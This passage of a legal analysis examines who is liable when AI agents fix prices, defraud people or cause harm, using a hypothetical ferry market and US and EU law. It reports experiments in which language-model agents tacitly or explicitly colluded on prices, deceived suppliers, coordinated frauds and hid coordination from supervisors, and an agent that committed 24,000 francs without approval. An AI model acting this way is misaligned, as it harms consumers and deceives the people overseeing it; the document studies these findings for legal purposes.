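In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for two competing firms. In each of a run's 300 periods, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents had no other contact. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. The researchers did not tell either agent that its rival was software or that it was a copy of the same model.

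In this market, firms that compete normally would charge 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. GPT-4 agents consistently priced above 1.47. With a prompt that stressed profit, they earned close to what a monopolist would. Agents given another prompt, which pointed out that undercutting a rival usually sells more, still charged 1.69 on average. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, prices averaged 1.79.

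The agents' notes partly explain this. Some contained warnings about price wars, so the researchers rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and found that its next price was higher. They also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion. It said no, because price-fixing is illegal, an answer that would have reassured a careful ferry manager.

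Both firms always ran the same model in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether sharing a model matters. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT. Four agents competed in each market without communicating, in every single-model, two-and-two and fully mixed combination. All-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 72 to 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, and all-DeepSeek markets captured 24 per cent. All-GPT markets captured none, though their prices drifted above the monopoly level instead of falling.

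Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, and those that included Claude were less so. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. This evidence suggests that which model the sellers use matters more than whether they all use the same one.

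Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for other differences that might break up the pattern. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical, patient agents | 22% |
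| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with full data on its rival's past prices and one with less | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model | 21% |
| One language-model agent and one older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three identical agents | 36% |
| Four identical agents | 11% |
| Five identical agents | 3% |

The pair of one larger and one smaller model took longer to settle, but the larger model came to lead on price and the smaller one followed. The researchers also tested a simple remedy on GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents priced 57 per cent above the competitive level, but 29 per cent below it when the prompt told them to avoid collusion. The researchers ran each condition only five times, though the gap is very large.

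Deployers also affect the result in less obvious ways. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price every period. Agents that worked from summaries, and revised a spread of possible prices only every 25 or 50 periods, drifted towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. The researchers avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific legal meaning. That caution is right, since the agents exchanged no messages.

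### Agents that can talk

Agents that can send messages often coordinate more. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, by Carlos Neves and Tanise Bussmann (Stanford Computational Antitrust, 2026), studies two language-model sellers that kept prices up without instructions to do so. According to its abstract, letting the sellers communicate reinforced this behaviour, and they even imitated human worries about collusion.

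The agents in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* traded in simulated auctions, with three buyers and three sellers in each game and eight rounds of sealed bids. Each agent had instructions to maximise its total profit. The prompt also described an optional chat channel, with no hint about what to use it for. Sellers used it to propose minimum prices and take turns winning the best trades. One wrote to another that they should "set all asks at 63 next cycle".

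Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of ten. Grok 4 scored at least seven in 75 per cent of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71 per cent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 per cent and GPT-4o in 23 per cent. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because o3 was also one of the models in the auctions. The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour, since it told agents that a separate system handled risk checks. But the agents' messages show the coordination clearly without a score. Models from different companies also coordinated with each other, and in one game both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro directed the sellers' prices.

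Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run businesses, has found similar conduct over longer periods. In its Vending-Bench Arena, agents manage rival vending machines at one location for a simulated year and try to make as much money as possible. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that underperformed, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports.

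In July 2026, Reece (2026) quoted TechCrunch's account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which come from three companies. The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later moved towards similar coordination.

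The tendency to collude varies widely between versions of a model. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models. Claude Fable 5 then formed them in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, had considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in those tests either, but all three models deceived their suppliers.

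Agents with different owners also meet outside simulations, for example on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for agents to post on and people to read. Researchers have also found that agents can sometimes hide their coordination from their supervisors.

### Agents told to defraud

The fraud case is different because a human wrongdoer sets the goal. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2025) simulates a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 malicious agents, all of them language models. The system prompt instructed the malicious agents to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money, but each agent decided how to do it and whether to work with the others.

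Many of the malicious agents cooperated, commenting approvingly on one another's posts and approaching the same victim from several accounts. When the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, 17 per cent of users lost money if the agents had no private channel, and 41 per cent did if the agents could share information and plan in private. The victims were fairly weak models, and stronger ones resisted much better, so these percentages do not predict how many people would fall for a real scheme. The comparison still shows that when someone orders a fraud, agents can greatly increase the harm by coordinating without being told to.

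Despite that extra coordination, the pensioners can still point to an underlying wrong, because the gang chose the fraud and is liable for its agents' part in it, just as a burglar is liable for damage done with his crowbar. The provider can therefore dispute only its own knowledge and help.

### Whether agreement takes a human mind

The auctions and vending games support the provider's fourth premise because the agents in them made explicit deals that no person had proposed. The other three premises are less certain.

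The first premise, that a facilitator is liable only if someone else commits a wrong, is nearly always correct, but some wrongs require no agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission has settled a series of cases against companies that invited a rival to fix prices and received no acceptance. An agent that suggests a price floor might therefore expose its deployer to liability even if every other agent refuses, though the Commission would still have to hold a person or company responsible for the suggestion. Only the Commission can enforce the statute it uses in these cases, so passengers could not sue under it.

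Like software, a company has no mind in law. Judges treat what its staff say and do as the company's own acts, and contract law has extended this approach to software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two firms' automated systems can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed its terms. Legislators wanted automated sales to be binding and were not thinking about cartels, so the Act does not settle what a conspiracy requires. But it weakens the claim that an agreement needs a human on at least one side.

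American antitrust law also requires less proof in civil cases than in criminal ones. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court required proof of intent for a criminal conviction but accepted that a civil claimant could succeed by proving an anticompetitive effect. The civil claimant must still prove an agreement. Four proposals might provide a basis for finding an agreement, or for identifying a wrongdoer in some other way.

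### Treating the agent's acts as the deployer's

The simplest proposal is to treat whatever a company's agent does as the company's own act. Companies are already liable for employees who break antitrust law against orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers that contributed money to attract conventions. Hilton's purchasing agent threatened a supplier that had not paid, although his managers had told him not to take part. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction.

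European law is similar. In *VM Remonts*, the Court of Justice distinguished employees, whose conduct counts as the company's, from independent contractors. The European Commission wrote in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that a pricing algorithm remains under the firm's control, like an employee or a consultant working under its direction. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but ferry companies can expect the Commission to follow them.

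The main legal objection is that Hilton was liable for a wrong its employee committed, whereas an agent commits no wrong of its own that could pass to its deployer. One answer is to treat the agent as the company's instrument. If a ferry company sets up a machine to negotiate with rivals' machines, the company is negotiating. This approach works well when the wrong consists of an agreement, because the messages contain its terms. It works less well for fraud, which requires an intent to deceive that the deployer may not have had.

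Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) also warn, in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, that penalties may be arbitrary when investigators cannot attribute coordination to a particular agent, and may fall unfairly on firms for behaviour they did not program. This concern is weaker when the agents leave a record of who offered what. A ferry company also sets its agents' goal, keeps the extra revenue and can instruct them not to collude, which worked well in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. Employers carry a similar risk with staff, since they cannot know what their staff are thinking.

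A claimant who attributed the agents' acts to the provider, because its training shaped both sides of the conversation, would defeat their own claim. If all ten agents that run on its model act for the provider, the provider has agreed only with itself, and the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company cannot conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary. A price-fixing claim therefore requires that the agents represent different companies.

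### Judging the agent by an objective standard

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that courts should apply objective standards to AI systems instead of looking for a state of mind. It compares AI programs to agents that act for human principals and create risks but have no intentions. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by handing a task to software. The law already applies objective standards to people. Courts can presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can ask whether its conduct met a standard of reasonable care. The people and companies behind the software would be liable.

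An objective standard suits wrongs such as defamation, in which a false and damaging statement harms its victim whether or not anyone meant it to. It suits price-fixing less well, because high fares are a foreseeable consequence of matching a rival's fares. A presumption that agents intend foreseeable consequences would therefore make a company liable for merely following the market. A judge could avoid this by applying the standard only to the messages and asking whether a reasonable reader would take them as an offer and an acceptance. The proposal would then reach much the same result as attributing the messages to the deployer.

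The second kind of standard, reasonable care, turns the claim into one about carelessness. Conspiracy and aiding and abetting law are not aimed at those who help a careless ferry company. Ayres and Balkin's approach is therefore more useful for suing a company directly than for finding a wrong that a provider helped to commit.

### Inferring culpability from design and use

Mukherjee and Chang propose an approach called operational agency, which uses evidence about an AI system to establish the fault of the people behind it. The degree to which the system pursues a goal stands in for intent, its capacity to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety measures for the standard of care. An investigator would then graph how developers, fine-tuners, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another, and use the graph to divide responsibility among the people and companies. Mukherjee and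 Chang stress that the approach does not make the AI a legal person.

In the ferry case, an investigator might find an instruction to maximise revenue, a written prediction that rivals would match a fare increase, and no safeguard against messages to competitors. This evidence and the graph would help a judge see which company made each choice. That would be particularly useful if a software firm had built the agents, because the firm and the ferry company would each blame the other.

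But the proxy is too weak to prove intent. Any agent set to maximise revenue pursues a goal, and giving it that goal shows only that the company wants to earn money, which is lawful. Missing safeguards are better evidence, but they show carelessness rather than intent. A judge who treated these features as proof of a conspiracy would be replacing the mental element of the wrong with something easier to prove. Mukherjee and Chang present their framework as a way to organise evidence, and it is convincing when judges use it only for that.

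### Barring the defence that the AI acted on its own

California has adopted the fourth proposal. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because the law applies to developers as well as users, it covers both a model provider and a ferry company.

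AB 316 bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant must still prove every element of the claim. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A provider accused of knowingly helping can still argue that it did not know about the agents' messages, because that argument does not depend on the AI's autonomy.

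A ferry company's position in California is harder to predict. If it argues that its software made the deal without anyone's approval, a judge may treat this as a version of the forbidden defence. The company would answer that it is denying there was an agreement, which the claimant must prove. The claimant has a good reply if the messages contain an offer and an acceptance, because the company's only remaining reason to deny an agreement is that software wrote them.

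### Why tacit collusion is generally lawful

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner knows that the other will match a price cut within the hour, so neither cuts, and both charge more than they would if they could cut prices secretly. Drivers pay as much as they would if the owners had met and agreed. American and European law still generally allow this if the owners have had no contact about prices.

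Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 TFEU require some form of agreement or coordination between firms. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice accepted that firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' existing and expected conduct, as long as they have no contact designed to influence one another.

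The other reason is that a ban would be hard to obey. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that ordering a seller in a market with few sellers to ignore its rivals' reactions would amount to ordering it to behave irrationally. Judges would end up deciding what each petrol station should charge. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that such sellers do reach a kind of agreement, since each price increase is an offer that rivals accept by following it, and that they could simply choose to compete. The courts have mostly followed Turner. As a Seventh Circuit judge, Posner ruled for the telephone companies in a 2015 case over text-message prices because the evidence pointed to tacit collusion rather than an express agreement.

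Turner's argument is weaker for software because a programmer can limit what an agent sees or tell it not to coordinate, whereas nobody can order a manager to forget what a rival will do next week. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, since investigators can test an algorithm in ways they cannot test a manager's mind. The experiments make this proposal more practical because anyone can run a model through simulated markets.

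Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially with small changes in wording, and Bichler and colleagues did so by changing how the agents received their data. A prohibition would therefore have to cover each company's whole set-up, which the provider of the underlying model may never see. Neither Section 1 nor Article 101 currently contains such a prohibition.

### Verdict on version B

In version B the agents message one another and settle on common fares. The Commission has a good case against the ferry companies under Article 101, because the messages are direct contact between competitors and each agent works under its own company's control. The companies would cite *Eturas*, in which the Court of Justice refused to presume that travel agencies had read a message in their booking system. But that message came from an outsider, and here each company's own agent read its rivals' messages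 and answered them.

In the United States, a civil claim against the companies is plausible but untested. The passengers could rely on *Hilton* and on the contract rule for automated systems. The companies would emphasise that the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* knew that joint action was intended, whereas no manager here did. The passengers seem to have the better argument, because otherwise a company could fix prices without liability by leaving the conversation to its agent. The claim would survive even if one agent then undercut the others, as Sol did with its $2.14 drinks, since American law prohibits the agreement itself. Prosecutors would struggle to prove the intent that a criminal conviction requires.

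The companies' position gets worse once a passenger's complaint reaches a manager. If a company reads the messages and leaves its agent running, it has adopted the arrangement and can no longer claim that no human accepted the deal.

So the provider's defence that there is no wrongdoer will probably fail in version B. The provider is still not liable, because it did not know about the messages and did nothing to encourage them. A claimant might use the reasoning in *Bouck* to argue that the provider knew whatever its model wrote. For a general model, that would give the provider knowledge of every message to and from every customer, so the knowledge requirement would no longer exclude anyone. The finding that the ferry companies have fixed prices matters much more in version D, where the provider has a record of the messages and its knowledge could relate to an actual cartel.

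### Verdict on version C

In version C the agents never communicate, and the four proposals do not help the passengers. If a judge attributes each agent's conduct to its company, the companies have watched one another's published fares and set their own in response. A reasonable manager might have set the same fares, so the companies meet an objective standard. Evidence that an agent predicted its rivals' responses shows only that it did what human managers lawfully do. AB 316 stops a company from blaming its software, but these companies do not need that defense.

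The shared model makes the case look more suspicious but does not change the answer. An agent might keep its fare high because it expects copies of itself to reason the same way, but that expectation is not a promise and cannot form a rim. The passengers also cannot assume that the shared model raised their fares. Lee found that some markets with a mix of models were more collusive than markets using only one of those models, and Keppo and colleagues found almost no effect once five identical agents were competing. High fares are more likely if only two or three companies sail each route.

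The companies have therefore committed no wrong in version C, and a provider cannot be liable for facilitating lawful conduct. This would hold even if the provider's own tests had shown that its model keeps prices high in small markets, and its staff had watched the ferry fares rise. The provider would know about the harm to passengers, but no doctrine of conspiracy, aiding or cartel facilitation treats that harm as a wrong. The passengers would need a claim that does not depend on anyone else's wrongdoing, such as one for a defective product.

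## Negligence, product liability and new statutes

The passengers in version C can win only if the provider itself committed a wrong or is liable for the agents as if they were its employees. Negligence depends on whether the provider was careless, product liability on whether its model was defective, and vicarious liability on whom the agents worked for. None of these claims requires proof that the provider knew about a particular customer.

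### What a careful provider would do

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused her loss. Judge Learned Hand, who also decided *Peoni* and the sugar dealers' appeal, gave a formula for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Under this formula, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

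Suppose it would cost a model provider $400,000 a year to compare accounts for signs of a gang. Without the comparison, there is a one in five chance each year that a gang takes $5 million through fraud, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. If the comparison would stop half of these frauds, it would save $500,000 a year on average, and a provider that skipped it would be careless. If it would stop only a third, it would save about $333,000 a year, and a reasonable provider could skip it.

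Negligence therefore reverses a provider's incentive not to check its accounts, because failing to check may itself be the breach. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on frontier AI developers, draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible where a developer's documents show that it found a risk and dealt with it, but a report of a risk that the developer then ignored would help the claimant.

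Duty is the harder element, because American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third party. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is an exception. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect the person in danger. The families in the Tumbler Ridge suits would benefit if a court found a similar relationship between a chatbot company and a user whose messages its staff had flagged. OpenAI could reply that a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess the threat.

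The duty is narrower still when the only loss is money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because they had suffered no injury or damage to property. Ferry passengers who overpaid and pensioners who lost their savings face the same obstacle because their losses are also purely financial.

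The exceptions mostly cover people with a close relationship to the defendant, such as a client who relies on a professional's advice. But most American courts hold that a bank owes no duty of care to a stranger whom its customer defrauds, and the pensioners are strangers to the model provider. The judge in *Bouck* initially let a negligence claim against Meta proceed, though the investors in that case had seen the fraudulent adverts on Meta's own platforms.

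### When the harm is a deliberate crime

A careless provider will argue that the gang caused the pensioners' losses, but a deliberate crime does not always break the chain of causation. A defendant generally remains liable if it was careless because it failed to guard against that crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after a series of burglaries cannot avoid liability for the next one by blaming the burglar. Similarly, preventing fraud is one of the main reasons a provider has filters.

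The provider has a better argument if the gang could easily have used another model. A claimant must normally show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and a gang refused by a careful provider might have defrauded the same pensioners with a rival's service or downloaded weights. The availability of a substitute can therefore defeat a negligence claim, although AC-Treuhand could not escape a cartel fine by arguing that another consultancy would have done its work. The pensioners would need evidence that the gang depended on this model, for example because others refused its requests.

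In a statement to US senators, the research institute LawAI listed problems with existing law, including that it would "under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI". The difficulties over duty and causation make that prediction plausible. The criminal often cannot pay, and courts hesitate to hold a company liable when it only made the crime easier.

Negligent entrustment covers one kind of deliberate or reckless misuse. For example, someone who lends his car to a friend he can see is drunk may be liable if the friend crashes. Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the supplier need only know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use the thing in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm.

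The Missouri Supreme Court applied the rule to a gun shop in *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016). Janet Delana had phoned the shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it within hours. The court let Delana's negligent entrustment claim proceed, although a federal statute barred her ordinary negligence claim.

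The mother's call resembles a bank's complaint to a model provider about a named customer's account. Under this rule, the provider would need only to have reason to expect fraud from that customer, whereas aiding and abetting would require it to know that a fraud was under way. A general warning that criminals use AI would not be enough, because entrustment depends on facts about the particular customer. The pensioners would still need a court to extend Section 390 beyond physical objects, since a hosted model is not one, and beyond physical harm, since they suffered none.

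### A model that is safe on its own

As Gabison and Xian explain, American product liability law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings, and an injured person can sue any firm in the supply chain. Liability is usually strict, meaning that it does not depend on how careful the company was. But courts deciding whether a design is defective often compare it with available alternatives, which brings the inquiry close to negligence.

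Whether a model is a product is unsettled. Gabison and Xian point out that software has features of both goods and services, and think that agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against the developer of a chatbot app to proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge accepted that the app could be a product and that the claims rested on its design, not on the ideas it expressed.

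None of the five versions of the ferry case involves a physical injury, so this variation adds one to raise the question of a group defect. Suppose the companies also let their agents choose departure times, and each agent picks a sensible slot. But ten of the agents run on the same model and read the same tide tables, so they all pick the same slot, and their ferries converge on a narrow harbour mouth in fog. The collisions injure passengers, although any one of the agents would have been harmless if the others had run on different software.

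The provider would say that its model worked as designed and that the danger came from the combination. Drug companies face a similar problem when medicines that are safe alone are dangerous together, and they must warn of interactions they know about or should have discovered. A manufacturer must consider the conditions in which people will foreseeably use its product. If most companies in a market buy from a few model providers, those conditions include other copies of the same model. The provider could also have found the problem by running ten copies together before release.

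The claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In a case about collusion, the evidence might resemble Andon Labs' vending tests, in which Claude Opus 5 joined cartels and its successor did not. The successor, which came a few months later, shows that a safer design was possible, but not that it was possible when Anthropic released Opus 5.

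A failure to warn may be easier to prove. The provider could tell deployers that agents running on the same model tend to make similar choices, and suggest that they stagger their departures. A ferry company would have good reason to follow that advice, but less reason to act on a warning that its agents might keep fares high, because its passengers would be the ones paying them.

Passengers in version C gain little from any of this. American product liability compensates for injury and property damage, but these passengers only overpaid. A fare-setting tool is also not obviously defective just because it earns its owner a lawful profit.

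### Whose employee is the agent?

Vicarious liability applies even if an employer chose and supervised its staff carefully. If a court treated an AI agent like an employee, it would have to decide who the employer was. The nearest comparison is a temporary worker who is recruited and trained by an agency but directed by a client. The client that controls the work is usually liable for it. A ferry company directs its AI agent, so it resembles the client, while the model provider resembles the agency.

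In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for careless advice from the chatbot on its website. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts that the chatbot told a grieving passenger he could book a full-price flight and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an argument the tribunal rejected.

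A deployer can also be liable for its own negligence. Gabison and Xian apply negligent selection to a company that chooses an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision to one that fails to monitor it. When the agent brings in other agents for parts of a task, they think negligent supervision fits better, since no human chose those agents.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to how the harmful step arose. If a person controls each step, Yao treats the agent as a tool and applies ordinary product law. If a person sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, Yao compares the person to someone who hires an independent contractor and so is not automatically liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent abandons the goal and pursues another, Yao calls this autonomous drift and compares it to an employee's "frolic", a departure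 from the job so complete that the employer is no longer liable. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design.

One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. This was not drift, because the sponsorship was a means to the man's goal. But he never approved it, and Yao would blame whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. The man would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

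Under Yao's proposal, a court would decide which rule applies by using the agent's log to determine whether a person set the goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. A developer would meet Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard of care if its system sought confirmation before risky acts, disclosed its uncertainty, checked that it was still on task and kept tamper-evident records. Missing records could count against the party that controlled them.

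In version B, the agents did not drift, because messaging a rival is an understandable step towards earning more. But the messages affected passengers and had legal consequences, so each agent should have asked a manager first. Liability would fall mainly on whoever built the agents without that check. That might be the provider if it sold finished agents, but it would be the ferry companies if they had built their own on a general model.

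The proposal gives judges something concrete to examine, and its emphasis on confirmation is sensible. The comparison with contractors is less convincing. If the client is excused, the victim can still sue a human contractor, who has assets. Excusing an agent's user works only if a developer is always available to pay instead. Hilton was also liable for an employee who disobeyed orders, so judges may be slow to excuse a company whose agent did something the company had not forbidden. Yao's cases involve one person and one system. With the ten ferries, each agent's log would show a reasonable choice of departure time, and the danger would be visible only to someone who read all ten logs.

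### Dividing a loss of 11 million

Suppose the harbour collisions cause 11 million dollars in losses. A jury assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the provider and 8 per cent to each of the ten ferry companies, one of which is insolvent.

Under joint and several liability, the passengers can collect all $11 million from the provider and leave it to recover what it can from the others. Each of the nine solvent companies owes it $880,000, or $7.92 million in total. The provider bears the remaining $3.08 million, which is its own $2.2 million plus the insolvent company's $880,000. Many courts would instead divide the insolvent company's share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. The provider would then bear 20/92 of the loss and each solvent company 8/92.

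If the law apportions liability purely by fault, each party owes only its own share, and the passengers lose the $880,000 that the insolvent company cannot pay.

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Around two hundred companies had made DES, and she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. If each ferry company ran a tenth of the sailings, each would owe $1.1 million, and the provider would owe nothing because it runs no ferries.

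| Rule | Provider pays | Each solvent company pays | Passengers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, missing share spread by fault | $2.39 million | $0.96 million | $11 million |
| By fault only | $2.2 million | $0.88 million | $10.12 million |
| By share of sailings | Nothing | $1.1 million | $9.9 million |

The figures are rounded, and they understate how much a provider could owe under joint and several liability. If all ten companies were insolvent, the provider would owe the full $11 million, compared with $2.2 million if the law apportioned damages by fault.

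In the fraud case, the gang will rarely pay anything. A jury might put 90 per cent of the fault on the gang and 10 per cent on a careless provider. If each defendant owed only its own share, the provider would owe $1.1 million of an $11 million loss. But under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the provider would owe the gang's share as well if its wrong was failing to protect the pensioners from that specific crime. California also keeps joint liability for economic losses, but limits each defendant to its own share for harms such as pain and distress.

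*Sindell*'s market-share liability does not fit the collisions, because the ferries and the model involved are known. A pensioner who has lost the gang's messages and cannot tell which of three providers' models wrote them might try to rely on it. But every maker of DES sold the same formula, whereas models differ in how easily a fraudster can get help from them. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers in 2001, partly because guns are not identical.

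### Two European directives

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces its 1985 product liability directive and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

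The directive deals unusually well with a model that causes harm only in combination with others. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. They can also order a company to disclose evidence. They may presume a defect if the company refuses, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Liable companies are jointly and severally responsible, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what they owe the victim. A provider that gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt.

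Passengers injured in the harbour could therefore have a strong claim. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data they do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the passengers who overpaid and the pensioners who lost their savings would have to rely on national law.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped claimants by making fault-based claims easier. For instance, it would have let judges presume a causal link between a company's breach and an AI system's output. It could have applied to financial loss wherever national law compensates for that. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of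 the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for legislation.

National judges are meanwhile developing the law themselves. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers. A provider whose model wrote a gang's messages could distinguish the case, because Google chose to publish the summaries on its own search page.

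### Bills in the United States

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle whether a model's developer or its user should pay when an agent causes harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main federal hacking statute requires intent, and that the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, without anyone being liable.

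The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would go furthest. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November 2026, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes it as a minimum standard that states may add to. The later discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

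The rule's scope depends on whose intention determines whether an action is unintended. If it is the deployer's, the rule would cover version B, in which no manager asked the agents to fix fares, but not the fraud, which the gang ordered. If it is the developer's, the rule would cover the fraud as well, and the provider would come close to insuring the public against harm caused by its customers.

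Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft that Targeted News Service dates to 7 October 2026, has a similar aim. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers only hacking and keeps a fault standard. It would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the Senate bill would create criminal as well as civil liability and would also apply to those who operate agents.

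The AI LEAD Act, which senators proposed in 2025, would instead apply product liability law to AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, private claimants and state and federal attorneys general could sue developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authority. But National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent. In the harbour example, ferry companies with 80 per cent of the fault might therefore seek dismissal and leave the provider to defend the case.

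Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act would shield them from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they published details of their models, including known failures. According to VentureBeat, a developer would lose that protection if it acted recklessly or took more than 30 days to update the published details. MultiState finds the same division among state bills. Some would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others offer a safe harbour to firms that follow recognised risk management practices. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal bills.

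The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, has drafted two model bills for states. One, on product liability, treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect their actual contributions. A developer could not pass its liability to another business by contract.

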